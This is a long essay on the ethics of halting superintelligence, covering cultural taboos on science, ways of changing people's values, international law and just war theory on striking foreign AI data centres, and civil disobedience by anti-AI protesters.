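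Attitudes to science and progress could make a large difference to a secret project. Suppose its organiser approaches researchers one at a time, and a tenth of those who refuse report her to the authorities. If one researcher in five would join, she needs about five approaches to find her first recruit, and she has a good chance of not being reported. If only one in 500 would join, she needs about 500 approaches, and about 50 people report her. Bostrom's worry about a single remaining fanatic matters less here, because building a leading AI model still takes a large team.

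### From *Erewhon* to relinquishment

Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that gave up its machines after a professor wrote a book arguing that they would one day replace humanity. The professor saw "no security" in machines having little consciousness yet, because they were developing much faster than animals or plants. His readers destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they agreed on after a long quarrel. A civil war halved the population, and the victorious anti-machine side wiped out all opposition. Later generations studied the old machines much as we study dead religions, and no sane person thought of rebuilding them.

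Butler traced the novel to "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He was writing satire, but the quarrel over the mangle raises a serious difficulty. The professor objected to what machines might become, so the people had no basis in his argument for destroying some and keeping others, and they had to pick an arbitrary date. Opponents of superintelligence can avoid this problem only if they can say which abilities they fear.

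*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made a similar proposal in earnest. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was afraid of robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", and cited the US decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He thought inspections would not be enough and that scientists would also have to adopt a strict code of ethics, so his plan relied on changing what they admired as well as what they could legally do.

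Joy's critics rejected his proposal for very different reasons. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) calls it arrogant to think that human logic can foresee the effects of research. The warning is fair but applies equally to confident predictions that the research will turn out well. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, by a founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, places Joy in a long line of theocrats and autocrats who attacked the pursuit of knowledge. This doesn't answer him, since an autocrat can be right about a danger. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, defended him against people who thought the dangers were fantasy, but objected to halting fields as broad as nanotechnology.

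Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) shows a society that has gone much further than Joy wanted. Its rulers took control of science after a war fought with anthrax bombs, and they keep nearly everyone healthy, comfortable and drugged. One of them, Mustapha Mond, gave up physics to take power. He admires a new paper on biology but forbids its publication because it might lead people to think life has a purpose beyond comfort.

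A post on the forum LessWrong, "Better a Brave New World than a dead one", compares that society with extinction. The title is easy to agree with, since people who are alive can be happy and their descendants might one day be free, but nobody faces a choice between the two as certainties. If such a society lasted forever and was worth half as much as a free future, choosing it would make sense only if the free path carried more than a 50% risk of extinction. Someone who put the risk at 5% would have to think the society was worth over 95% as much as a free future, even if it removed the danger completely.

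In a reply to the post, a reader who thought the risk from AI was fairly low complained that fear was drawing people towards horrific "solutions", such as destroying all technology or starting a world war. Much of this disagreement is about the size of the risk, and the rest is about whether a society has to give up so much to avoid superintelligence.

### Can a taboo stay narrow?

A taboo is a rule that people follow without weighing the costs and benefits each time. Most opponents of superintelligence want a narrow taboo. One participant in the forum debates imagines a moratorium on general AI under which people would keep trying to lengthen life, settle nearby space and manage the climate. H.F., another participant, sketched a much broader halt, in which people stay the dominant intelligent species for over 10,000 years and narrow AI either stalls or is banned too. In January 2024 H.F.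 added that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic.

*Humanity and science are incompatible* argues that even a narrow taboo would lead to a taboo on science itself, because each development since the first farmers has led to the next. But people can decline to take the next step without undoing the previous ones, for example by refusing to build a superintelligence while still using calculators.

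A better argument for the same conclusion is political. In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen had answered warnings about AI with what he considered very poor arguments. He guessed that they believed in a single "Dial of Progress", which controls how freely people may build anything from AI to houses. On this theory, the public can't handle nuance, so any warning about AI turns the dial down for everything. The resulting rules would favour established companies and obstruct useful products without preventing a catastrophe.

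Mowshowitz thinks the theory is incomplete but partly true. During the Covid pandemic, people mostly fought over whether to have more or fewer restrictions. Those who cared about the details won somewhat more sensible rules on masks and outdoor meetings, which suggests that nuance is hard but possible. He proposes that people who fear AI also campaign for faster progress in housing, energy and medicine, and that AI enthusiasts stop defending it with arguments they know to be weak. If society really could only choose between more and less progress overall, he would choose as much as possible, despite the risk from AI.

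The taboos on nuclear weapons and human cloning suggest that a narrow taboo is possible. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain this, since the United States also held back against enemies that had no such weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they somehow had to destroy the taboo, so they evidently saw it as an obstacle. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed attempts to clone a person, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Neither taboo stopped hospitals from using radioactive tracers or biologists from cloning horses and monkeys.

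The taboos on nuclear weapons and human cloning both spread to neighbouring fields. Fear of the bomb probably made people more hostile to nuclear power, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning was worded so broadly that Britain voted against it to protect stem cell research. A taboo on superintelligence might likewise hold back some harmless AI. But neither taboo turned people against technology in general, contrary to the theory that attitudes to all technologies rise and fall together.

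The precedents give less reason to expect a taboo to hold. The nuclear taboo is against using the weapons, and nine countries still have them, whereas a superintelligence might be deadly as soon as somebody built it. The nuclear taboo may also be weaker than it looks, since nearly 60% of Americans in a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians but spared 20,000 US soldiers. A taboo on cloning is easier to maintain, because few people want a clone and no government expects cloning to make it rich or powerful. Even so, disapproval didn't stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from editing the genes of human embryos, which led to the birth of twins in 2018. That taboo was also backed by law, and a court sent him to prison.

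### Ways of changing minds

Even a sensible taboo could come about in a way that wrongs people. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would make it fail. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. He could have defended a secret campaign of manipulation if it prevented extinction. But nobody outside such a campaign could check whether its organisers had judged the danger correctly.

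Openness is therefore one test of a way of changing people's values. It also matters whether people can reject the new values and whether a later society can reverse the change:

| Means | Can those who use it be open about it? | Can people reject it? | Can a later society reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, with better arguments |
| Social stigma | Yes | Yes, at a personal cost | Yes, sometimes very fast |
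| Schooling | Yes | Not as small children, but perhaps later | Slowly, over a generation |
| Censorship | About the rule, but not about what it hides | Only with difficulty | Only if copies survive |
| Indoctrination | Rarely | No, if it works | Perhaps only with help from outsiders |

Open argument passes all three tests if it is honest. Mowshowitz complains that people who believe in a single dial use "arguments as soldiers", without caring whether each one is true. Campaigners against AI could do the same by exaggerating the harm that technology does in general. A person who believes a lie about a danger hasn't had a fair chance to reject the conclusion. Enthusiasts can't object to persuasion itself, because societies already teach people to admire invention through science fairs, prizes and advertising.

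Stigma makes an activity shameful even where it is legal. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash against AI researchers could slow them sooner than regulation would. Stigma probably helped to reduce smoking, along with taxes and better evidence of the harm. But it also makes people hide their opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Many citizens of communist Eastern Europe pretended to support their governments until the protests of 1989 showed them how many others had been pretending. A stigma on AI research might hide opposition to a ban, making the ban look much more secure than it was. It could also silence a scientist who found good evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Stigma does less damage if people direct it at the work rather than at those who did the work when it was legal and respectable.

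Schools can't avoid teaching values, even to children too young to evaluate them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices that children will want to make for themselves later. A school could respect this right by teaching the case against superintelligence along with the best objections to that case, while continuing to teach computer science.

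The Amish, a Christian group in North America, show that a community can value progress less without keeping its members ignorant of the alternative. They decide which technologies to accept by asking how each would affect family and community life, and members join by choosing baptism as adults or near-adults. The choice isn't perfectly free, since formal schooling usually ends at about 14 and people who leave after baptism may be shunned. Still, an Amish teenager who wants to be an engineer can move to the next town, whereas she would have nowhere to go if the whole world adopted such values.

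Censorship meant to shape values goes further than keeping a weapon's design secret, because it aims to stop people from wanting something. *Revisiting Brave New World Revisited Chapter 3* begins with Mond explaining why his government bans Shakespeare. He says it forbids old books, especially beautiful ones, because they might attract people to old things. Although he can announce the ban, he can't let his subjects read the plays to judge whether the ban is wise.

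Indoctrination means making people hold a belief so firmly that contrary evidence can't change their minds. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, nurses teach infants of the lower castes to hate books by giving them electric shocks whenever they reach for one. In the early 1930s Huxley suggested that dictatorship and "scientific propaganda" might be the only means of saving humanity from anarchy. But indoctrination is a poor way to manage a danger that people don't yet understand. People who had learned to dread all AI research would keep the ban after the danger had passed, and might also refuse to do the safety research that could end the danger.

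### Which values should judge?

People who have adopted new values usually approve of the change that produced them. Most of Huxley's citizens like their lives and would vote to keep them. *Eutopia is Scary* similarly observes that we see real historical changes, such as votes for women, as moves from absurd conditions towards normal ones. It predicts that even a much better future would shock us if we arrived in it suddenly. So neither our dislike of a society that had lost interest in science nor its members' contentment would prove whether it was better or worse than ours.

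Neither set of values makes a good judge by itself. Slaveholders could have vetoed abolition if the old values always decided, and any indoctrination that worked would be justified if the new ones did. Bernard Williams suggested that people's acceptance of a power doesn't justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance. We can apply this by asking whether people would keep their values after learning how they came to have them. A man who found out about the electric shocks would have reason to doubt his hatred of books. A woman who turned against slavery after reading Frederick Douglass's account of his life as a slave would have no such reason, because she had learned something true about slavery.

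A narrow taboo on superintelligence does well by this standard because it requires few new values. Almost everybody already thinks it would be terrible to kill eight billion people, so campaigners mainly have to change what people believe about the danger. A general turn against science is much harder to justify because many people would have to stop caring about something they now value deeply.

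People who value science only as a means to other things may be able to admire it less without changing their basic values. If a kind of research is likely to cause far more deaths than it prevents, they should already stop admiring it, given the values they have. But they should also want people to notice if the facts change, much as the brother in the earlier example wants his sister to have penicillin only while it helps her. So they have their own reason to oppose indoctrination, which would leave people disliking research even after it had become safe and useful.

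People who think knowledge is valuable in itself can accept a law against building a superintelligence and still regret the knowledge lost as a result. They should be more troubled by a society in which nobody is curious any more, because its members would be missing something without noticing. They therefore have a reason to prefer a law that people obey with regret to a culture of indifference to knowledge, even if indifference would make the law easier to enforce. If they thought that only indifference could prevent extinction, they might still accept it, but they would see a loss that someone who values knowledge only for its uses would not recognise.

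### The dangers of standing still

The best-known objection on LessWrong to slowing down is a short story. In *Why safety is not safe* (2009), the forum writer RWallace imagines a librarian in the year 3009, who travels by horse and cart and tries to find out why the civilisation that flew to the Moon disappeared. Progress had stopped without any great war or plague, and humanity dies out on Earth as the Sun slowly brightens. RWallace thinks people overlook dangers that are slow rather than violent.

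The essay's real example is China. In the early fifteenth century Chinese ships, arguably better than any in Europe, sailed as far as East Africa. By the sixteenth century the fleets had vanished, for political reasons that historians still dispute. Europe carried on exploring, and RWallace argues that humanity has always recovered in this way, with other civilisations continuing when one faltered. A worldwide turn against progress would leave no one to carry on. This is a good argument against making everyone share one attitude to science. However, giving up ocean voyages isn't the same as giving up science, and China didn't collapse when it stopped them.

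The danger of stagnation depends on the other risks a society faces. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. Over H.F.'s 10,000 years that adds up to about 1%. Man-made dangers are probably much greater. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics carried an extra risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. At 0.01% a year it would be 37%. A society therefore has little reason to hurry because of the brightening Sun, but the weapons people already have are a strong reason to keep improving vaccines and diplomacy.

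One commenter on the essay replied that the disagreement is largely empirical, since it depends on whether stagnation or a badly made AI is the greater danger. Others debated whether a collapsed civilisation could recover. Some pointed out that miners have already taken most of the ores near the surface, and one answered that ruined buildings and machines would be a better source of metal than any rock.

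A taboo only on building superintelligence avoids much of the objection. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit without superintelligence. A society could keep doing such things for centuries while maintaining the taboo. But a general turn against science would leave even people terrified of AI worse off, since nuclear weapons would still exist and new vaccines would be harder to make.

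### Bad values that last

A mistaken change of values might also be impossible to correct. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats an early lock-in event, which would leave later generations unable to change course, as a major obstacle to a good future. It also rejects two arguments, from present moral agreement and from past moral progress, for expecting people to end up with good moral views anyway. The *Better Futures* series, which includes the paper, considers it likely that early choices will soon begin to have lasting effects. If so, we can't count on our descendants to value science again after we have taught them to despise it.

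A society led to value science less might later come to value it again. The Soviet government spent seventy years teaching its citizens that religion was false, but according to the Pew Research Center, the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008. Parents and grandparents had passed the religion on at home. Few families could teach chip design at home, so technical knowledge might be harder to recover than faith.

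Supporters of a halt can also reply that superintelligence is the most powerful tool for locking in values, since it could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes long after his death. A ban removes that tool, at least while the ban lasts. This is a strong defence of a ban, but not of using indoctrination to secure one, because the values of people who can't question them are already partly locked in.

In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace worries about how a halt would end. Governments would probably set it up, so they would also decide when and on what terms to resume. Researchers might use the time to start a project that could build a safe superintelligence, only for authoritarians to take it over. Citizens could resist this only if some of them understood the technology well enough to tell what the project was doing. A society that had taught its cleverest people to find the subject shameful would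 have to trust what its government said about the project.

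## May states use force against another country's AI project?

A halt that most of the world supports can still fail if one government refuses to join and builds a superintelligence on its own territory. The others could offer it incentives or cut off its supplies, but if neither worked, they would have to accept the danger or attack.

### A treaty backed by airstrikes

In a March 2023 essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky argued that states should be ready to attack. He wanted governments to agree to shut down the large clusters that train AI, cap the compute anyone could use in a training run, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every AI chip sold. Armed forces would get no exemption. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to say openly that they would run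 some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Some readers concluded that he wanted to use nuclear weapons. He replied that he had meant the risk that the other country would retaliate with them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he adds that a conventional missile could destroy a data centre, and he calls the taboo on using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs of the post-war era. He has in mind a strike to protect a ban that already worked elsewhere.

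Yudkowsky's 2026 example is North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs by the estimate he uses. If it stole chips and built a data centre that nobody could monitor, he argues, diplomats should tell it that the United States and China are terrified, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless it shuts down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he thinks that risk should not prevent a strike. He wants the threat to be plain because misunderstandings have started wars. On one account he mentions, Hitler took Britain's polite warnings about Poland as a sign of weakness.

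Yudkowsky admitted in 2023 that this would be extraordinary, since treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and said he didn't expect governments to do it. Such a clear threat makes defiance less likely, but if a country defies it anyway, the coalition may feel it has to bomb a doubtful target to keep its word.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states already deter one another without any agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that raced to build superintelligence alone would have to expect its rivals to disable the project first. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks. Physical strikes would come only after that, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be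 unnecessary.

Yudkowsky would attack a project because it might kill everyone, including the people building it. Under MAIM, a state would also attack because its rival might keep control of the superintelligence and dominate the world, so even a project that everyone knew to be safe would be a target. The second reason is harder to justify, since a state doesn't wrong its neighbour by becoming more powerful, although a government that expects its rival to overthrow it has good reason to be afraid.

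MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the claim that states will behave this way from the claim that they should. Economists can predict that companies will fix prices without approving of it, and it is just as possible to expect sabotage and think it wrong. Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises, taking the United States as the country in the lead and China as the one that feels threatened:

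| Premise | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% | A small lead could grow fast once AI does the research | Even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China won't trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China may fear escalation, and no clear line marks when to act |
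| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | Americans would much rather avoid a world war | It may think China is bluffing, or carry on at protected sites |

Multiplied together, the estimates imply about a 25% chance that the prediction is right and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Some of those attacks would lead to further racing rather than war, but 17% is still alarming for something meant to keep the peace.

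Whether governments should try to establish MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help alignment research, and how good a future shared with China would be. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make deterrence more stable by agreeing which actions would provoke which responses, letting rivals inspect their data centres, and building large data centres far from cities. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They intend the standoff to be temporary.

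Others would rather not rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand shocks from advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience is a sensible response to a hostile country with better AI, but it offers little protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

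### How likely are such attacks?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash asked whether the race could tempt states into war. They developed a framework for what creates pressure for a preventive attack and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches humans. In general, a state has more reason to strike early if it expects a large shift in power toward a rival, thinks the rival will be hostile once stronger, and believes an attack would work without too much harm to itself.

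Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent another state's. This counts against MAIM as a prediction, since under MAIM the attackers would be the states that are behind. It also points to a different moral danger, which is that a country that already had AGI could bomb its rivals' laboratories and claim to be saving humanity from reckless developers. Outsiders might struggle to tell whether the claim was sincere.

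Much depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI points out that telling politicians how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

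### Pre-emptive and preventive war

Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible, distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive war. A pre-emptive attack forestalls an enemy who is about to strike. A preventive attack uses force against a danger that is expected but not yet imminent, such as a rival's growing strength. Michael Walzer defends Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 as pre-emptive, because Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed a vital shipping route. Historians dispute whether Egypt was going to attack. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive, though its supporters often called it pre-emptive.

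The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this right also covers an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the US secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

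A half-built data centre falls far short of that standard. It need not even be preparation for an armed attack, since its owners may hope to use it for peaceful purposes such as curing cancer. A government could instead plead necessity, which sometimes excuses a state for breaking international law to avert a grave and imminent peril. But the UN's International Law Commission, which set out the conditions for this plea, doesn't allow it for breaches of the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression.

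The main moral reason for such a strict rule is that almost every country can find some future danger in a rival. A UN panel warned in 2004 against preventive attacks by individual states, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". If fear of a Chinese data centre entitled the United States to bomb it, China could claim the same right against American companies, which have built some of the most capable systems so far. Yudkowsky can reply that bombing one American site today would save nobody, because no ban exists to stop the rest. But that reply gives no reason for restraint to a state that thinks it could stop every leading project at once.

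Leaders can also be wrong about which dangers are intolerable. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but held back. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and President Nixon visited Beijing eight years later. However, China could still be deterred once it had nuclear weapons, and a superintelligence might leave nobody able to deter it, so some people would treat a project to build one as what Walzer calls a supreme emergency.

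### An unmonitored data centre

Suppose a country that never joined a treaty like MIRI's installs 100,000 smuggled chips in a desert and turns inspectors away. Foreign intelligence agencies believe the country is about to train a general AI far above the treaty's limit. Just war theorists would normally ask whether other states had a just cause for using force, the authority to use it, and a reasonable prospect of success. They would also ask whether those states had run out of peaceful options and whether force would do more good than harm.

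Preventing everyone's death would be a just cause if the danger were real, even if the builders meant well. But it is hard to know what another country's data center is for, since it might only be forecasting the weather or running chatbots. A refusal to admit inspectors doesn't prove much. Saddam Hussein, who wanted Iran to keep believing he had weapons of mass destruction, obstructed inspectors for years, and the invaders of 2003 found that he no longer had them.

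The last-resort condition requires states to try only those peaceful measures that have a fair chance of working in time. Once running, the site could exceed the treaty's training limit a hundredfold in under twelve days, while economic sanctions usually take years to work. But a data centre that size takes many months to build, and satellites would probably spot it. A coalition that did nothing during construction and then said only bombing was fast enough would therefore be partly to blame for its lack of options. It could have blocked the supply of chips, offered a share in the benefits of safe AI, or promised not to attack a government that admitted inspectors.

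Whether the strike would be proportionate depends heavily on the nuclear arsenal of the country that owns the data centre. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the site will produce an AI that kills all eight billion people, and that a strike would halve this chance. The strike would then save 40 million lives in expectation. Suppose it also carries a 2% risk of nuclear retaliation. If the country has a small arsenal and its retaliation would kill ten million people, the expected death toll is 200,000, far below the number saved. But Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die, mostly of famine, after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A 2% risk of that means 100 million expected deaths, more than the strike would save. Against a country with a large arsenal, the site would need to carry more than a 2.5% chance of killing everyone for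 the strike to save more lives than it took in expectation.

Nobody could estimate these probabilities very accurately, and someone who gives weight to future generations will be more willing to strike, because humanity would probably survive a nuclear war. Still, on these numbers, enforcement would fall largely on weaker states. If the rule spared the largest nuclear powers in practice, every other country that wanted advanced AI would also have a reason to acquire nuclear weapons first.

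Just war theory requires a reasonable prospect of success. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, dates this requirement to the sixteenth century and notes that governments have overestimated their chances for as long as they have fought wars. Success also has to mean more than destroying the target. NATO's victory over Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011 was nearly certain, but the country collapsed afterwards. If states used force to uphold an AI treaty, success would mean that the targeted state didn't later build a superintelligence somewhere else.

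Renic also describes a separate standard for limited attacks such as a single missile strike, which the political theorist Daniel Brunstetter calls a "presumption against escalation". Under this standard, a limited attack should replace a larger war rather than be a step towards one. MAIM fits the standard badly because its threats work partly by convincing a rival that worse will follow. A treaty could come closer if its members promised in advance to attack only the forbidden site, though they couldn't guarantee that the other side wouldn't escalate.

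### Did bombing Osirak work?

The closest precedent is Israel's attack on the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. France had supplied the reactor, and Iraq had not yet started it up. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make bombs. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

Yudkowsky cites Osirak as a precedent for striking a country outside the treaty. He thinks that without the attack, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 study that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq had not fully committed to building a bomb before the attack. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein began a secret and much more determined programme. After the 1991 Gulf War,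 inspectors found that Iraq had been working on large-scale uranium enrichment.

Both accounts may be partly right, because the bombing could have closed off one route to a weapon while making Iraq keener to find another. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without it. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and there is no good evidence that Syria tried to replace it, but civil war broke out there four years later. These cases suggest that the effect of a strike depends on how badly the targeted government wants the technology and how easily it can start again.

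A state that lost a data centre would still have its researchers, and it could keep copies of its code elsewhere. It might spread its next chips over many small buildings. But few factories can make those chips, so a strict export ban could make the damage last. Without such a ban, a strike might delay the project by only a few months. A strike could also end whatever access inspectors had. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so outsiders knew less about its uranium than before.

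The calculation for the desert site assumed that a strike would halve the danger. If the strike instead led the government to hide a project it would otherwise have abandoned, the danger could rise, and the strike would be a mistake even if it killed nobody.

### Who could authorise a strike?

The UN Security Council can declare a situation a threat to peace and authorise force even if no attack is imminent, so its approval would settle most of the legal objections to a preventive strike. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council would not authorise an attack on an American or Chinese project, though it might act against North Korea.

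A treaty could provide another kind of authority if its members agreed in advance to let the others stop a forbidden project on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty does something similar by giving the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government in power at the time objects. In any case, members can't consent on behalf of a country that stayed out, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about most. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

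Requiring authorization also matters morally, because it forces states that want to attack to convince others. The United States and China suspect each other of using safety as an excuse, so if both judged a site dangerous enough to bomb, their agreement would be much better evidence of the danger than either one's word. But two powerful countries can share an interest in keeping a third weak, so evidence that neutral governments could examine would be better still. Even with approval, a strike isn't worthwhile if it would not achieve its aim.

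The lack of Security Council approval may not always settle whether force is justified. NATO bombed Yugoslavia without it in 1999 to stop atrocities in Kosovo, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. But those atrocities were already happening and outsiders could document them, whereas a government that bombed a data centre without approval would be asking other countries to trust its prediction of harm.

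### When is computing a lawful target?

Whether a state may go to war is a separate question from what it may attack once it is fighting, and the law of armed conflict binds aggressors and victims alike. The war in the Gulf made the second question a practical one for data centres. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) describes failures at banks, payment firms and Careem, the region's main taxi and delivery app, which took 48 hours to recover fully.

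Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if its current or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software would normally qualify. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough by itself, because the particular building has to be serving the military. If attackers are in doubt, they must treat the building as civilian.

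Iran's justification therefore matters, but reports of it differ. The Intercept (2026) quotes state television as saying that the strikes were meant to "highlight" the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security gives the word as "identify". If "identify" is the right translation, Iran admitted to acting unlawfully, because an attacker must establish what a building is used for before bombing it. Lawfare reports a firmer claim, that the US military used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. It adds that American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March.

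Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, since no public evidence shows whether any military was using the buildings. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) notes that this will often be hard to discover, because cloud companies move work between sites and hide what each one is doing.

An attacker may have to spare even a lawful target, because the harm to civilians must not be excessive. Suppose one hall of a data centre serves an army and nine serve hospitals and banks. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as military and not count the damage to the other nine halls, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would count it. On both views, attackers have to consider patients who would foreseeably die if hospital systems failed, but can ignore mere inconvenience, such as people being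 unable to check their bank balances.

These rules are poorly suited to a rogue superintelligence project. If a private company is training a general AI and no army uses it, the data centre contributes nothing to any fighting. It is a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful even if the AI might kill everyone. A government could justify an attack by its enemy's future military use of the AI only if that use were almost certain and the advantage of preventing it were not speculative. A 1% chance of catastrophe would not qualify. States that wanted to enforce a ban by airstrike would therefore have to change this law or openly break it.

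Changing the law to let states bomb civilian computers for what they might one day produce would also be dangerous, because it would have given Iran a better excuse in March. A narrower exception could cover only large training clusters where inspection had been refused. A treaty could also require its members to keep such clusters separate from ordinary cloud services and far from towns, so that stopping a member that broke the ban would not cut off a hospital's cloud services.

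## May private people break the law or use violence to stop AI?

In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a jail term for helping to chain shut the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Four months earlier, someone had set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in the same city. Fear of human extinction apparently motivated both crimes, but they are morally very different.

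Private people who want to stop AI might protest lawfully, go on hunger strike, break the law peacefully, damage property or attack people. Lawful protests such as marches and petitions hardly need justification, because anyone who disagrees can ignore them, and campaigners who turn out to be wrong about AI have wronged nobody by taking part. The other methods put pressure on people who can't ignore them as easily.

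### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Kaufmyn belongs to Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI. On 22 February 2025 its members locked a chain across OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

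The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or a government policy. Protesters accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. They may break a different law from the one they object to, for example by trespassing to protest against a war.

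The blockade fits this definition fairly well, since the protesters acted openly, hurt no one and stayed until the police came. Kaufmyn fought the charges, but defending yourself in court is part of obeying the law, and she turned up to serve her sentence. Guido Reichstadter, who was charged with her, is a less clear case. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that police arrested him outside the building for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away. Breaking a court order can be open and principled, but it is harder to describe as respect for the law.

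Rawls thought that even genuine civil disobedience needed a justification. In a democracy that is reasonably just, he normally required that:

- the protest opposes a serious and clear injustice, such as denying some citizens the vote;
- ordinary political appeals have already failed;
- other groups with equally good complaints could do the same without a general breakdown of respect for the law.

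It is hard to show that the blockade meets the requirement of clear injustice. A law against Black people voting is plainly unjust, but programmers working in an office look harmless unless you accept an argument about what they will eventually build. Protesters can answer that it is unjust to impose even a small risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. Their complaint is then about justice as well as forecasts, but it still depends on a credible forecast of that risk.

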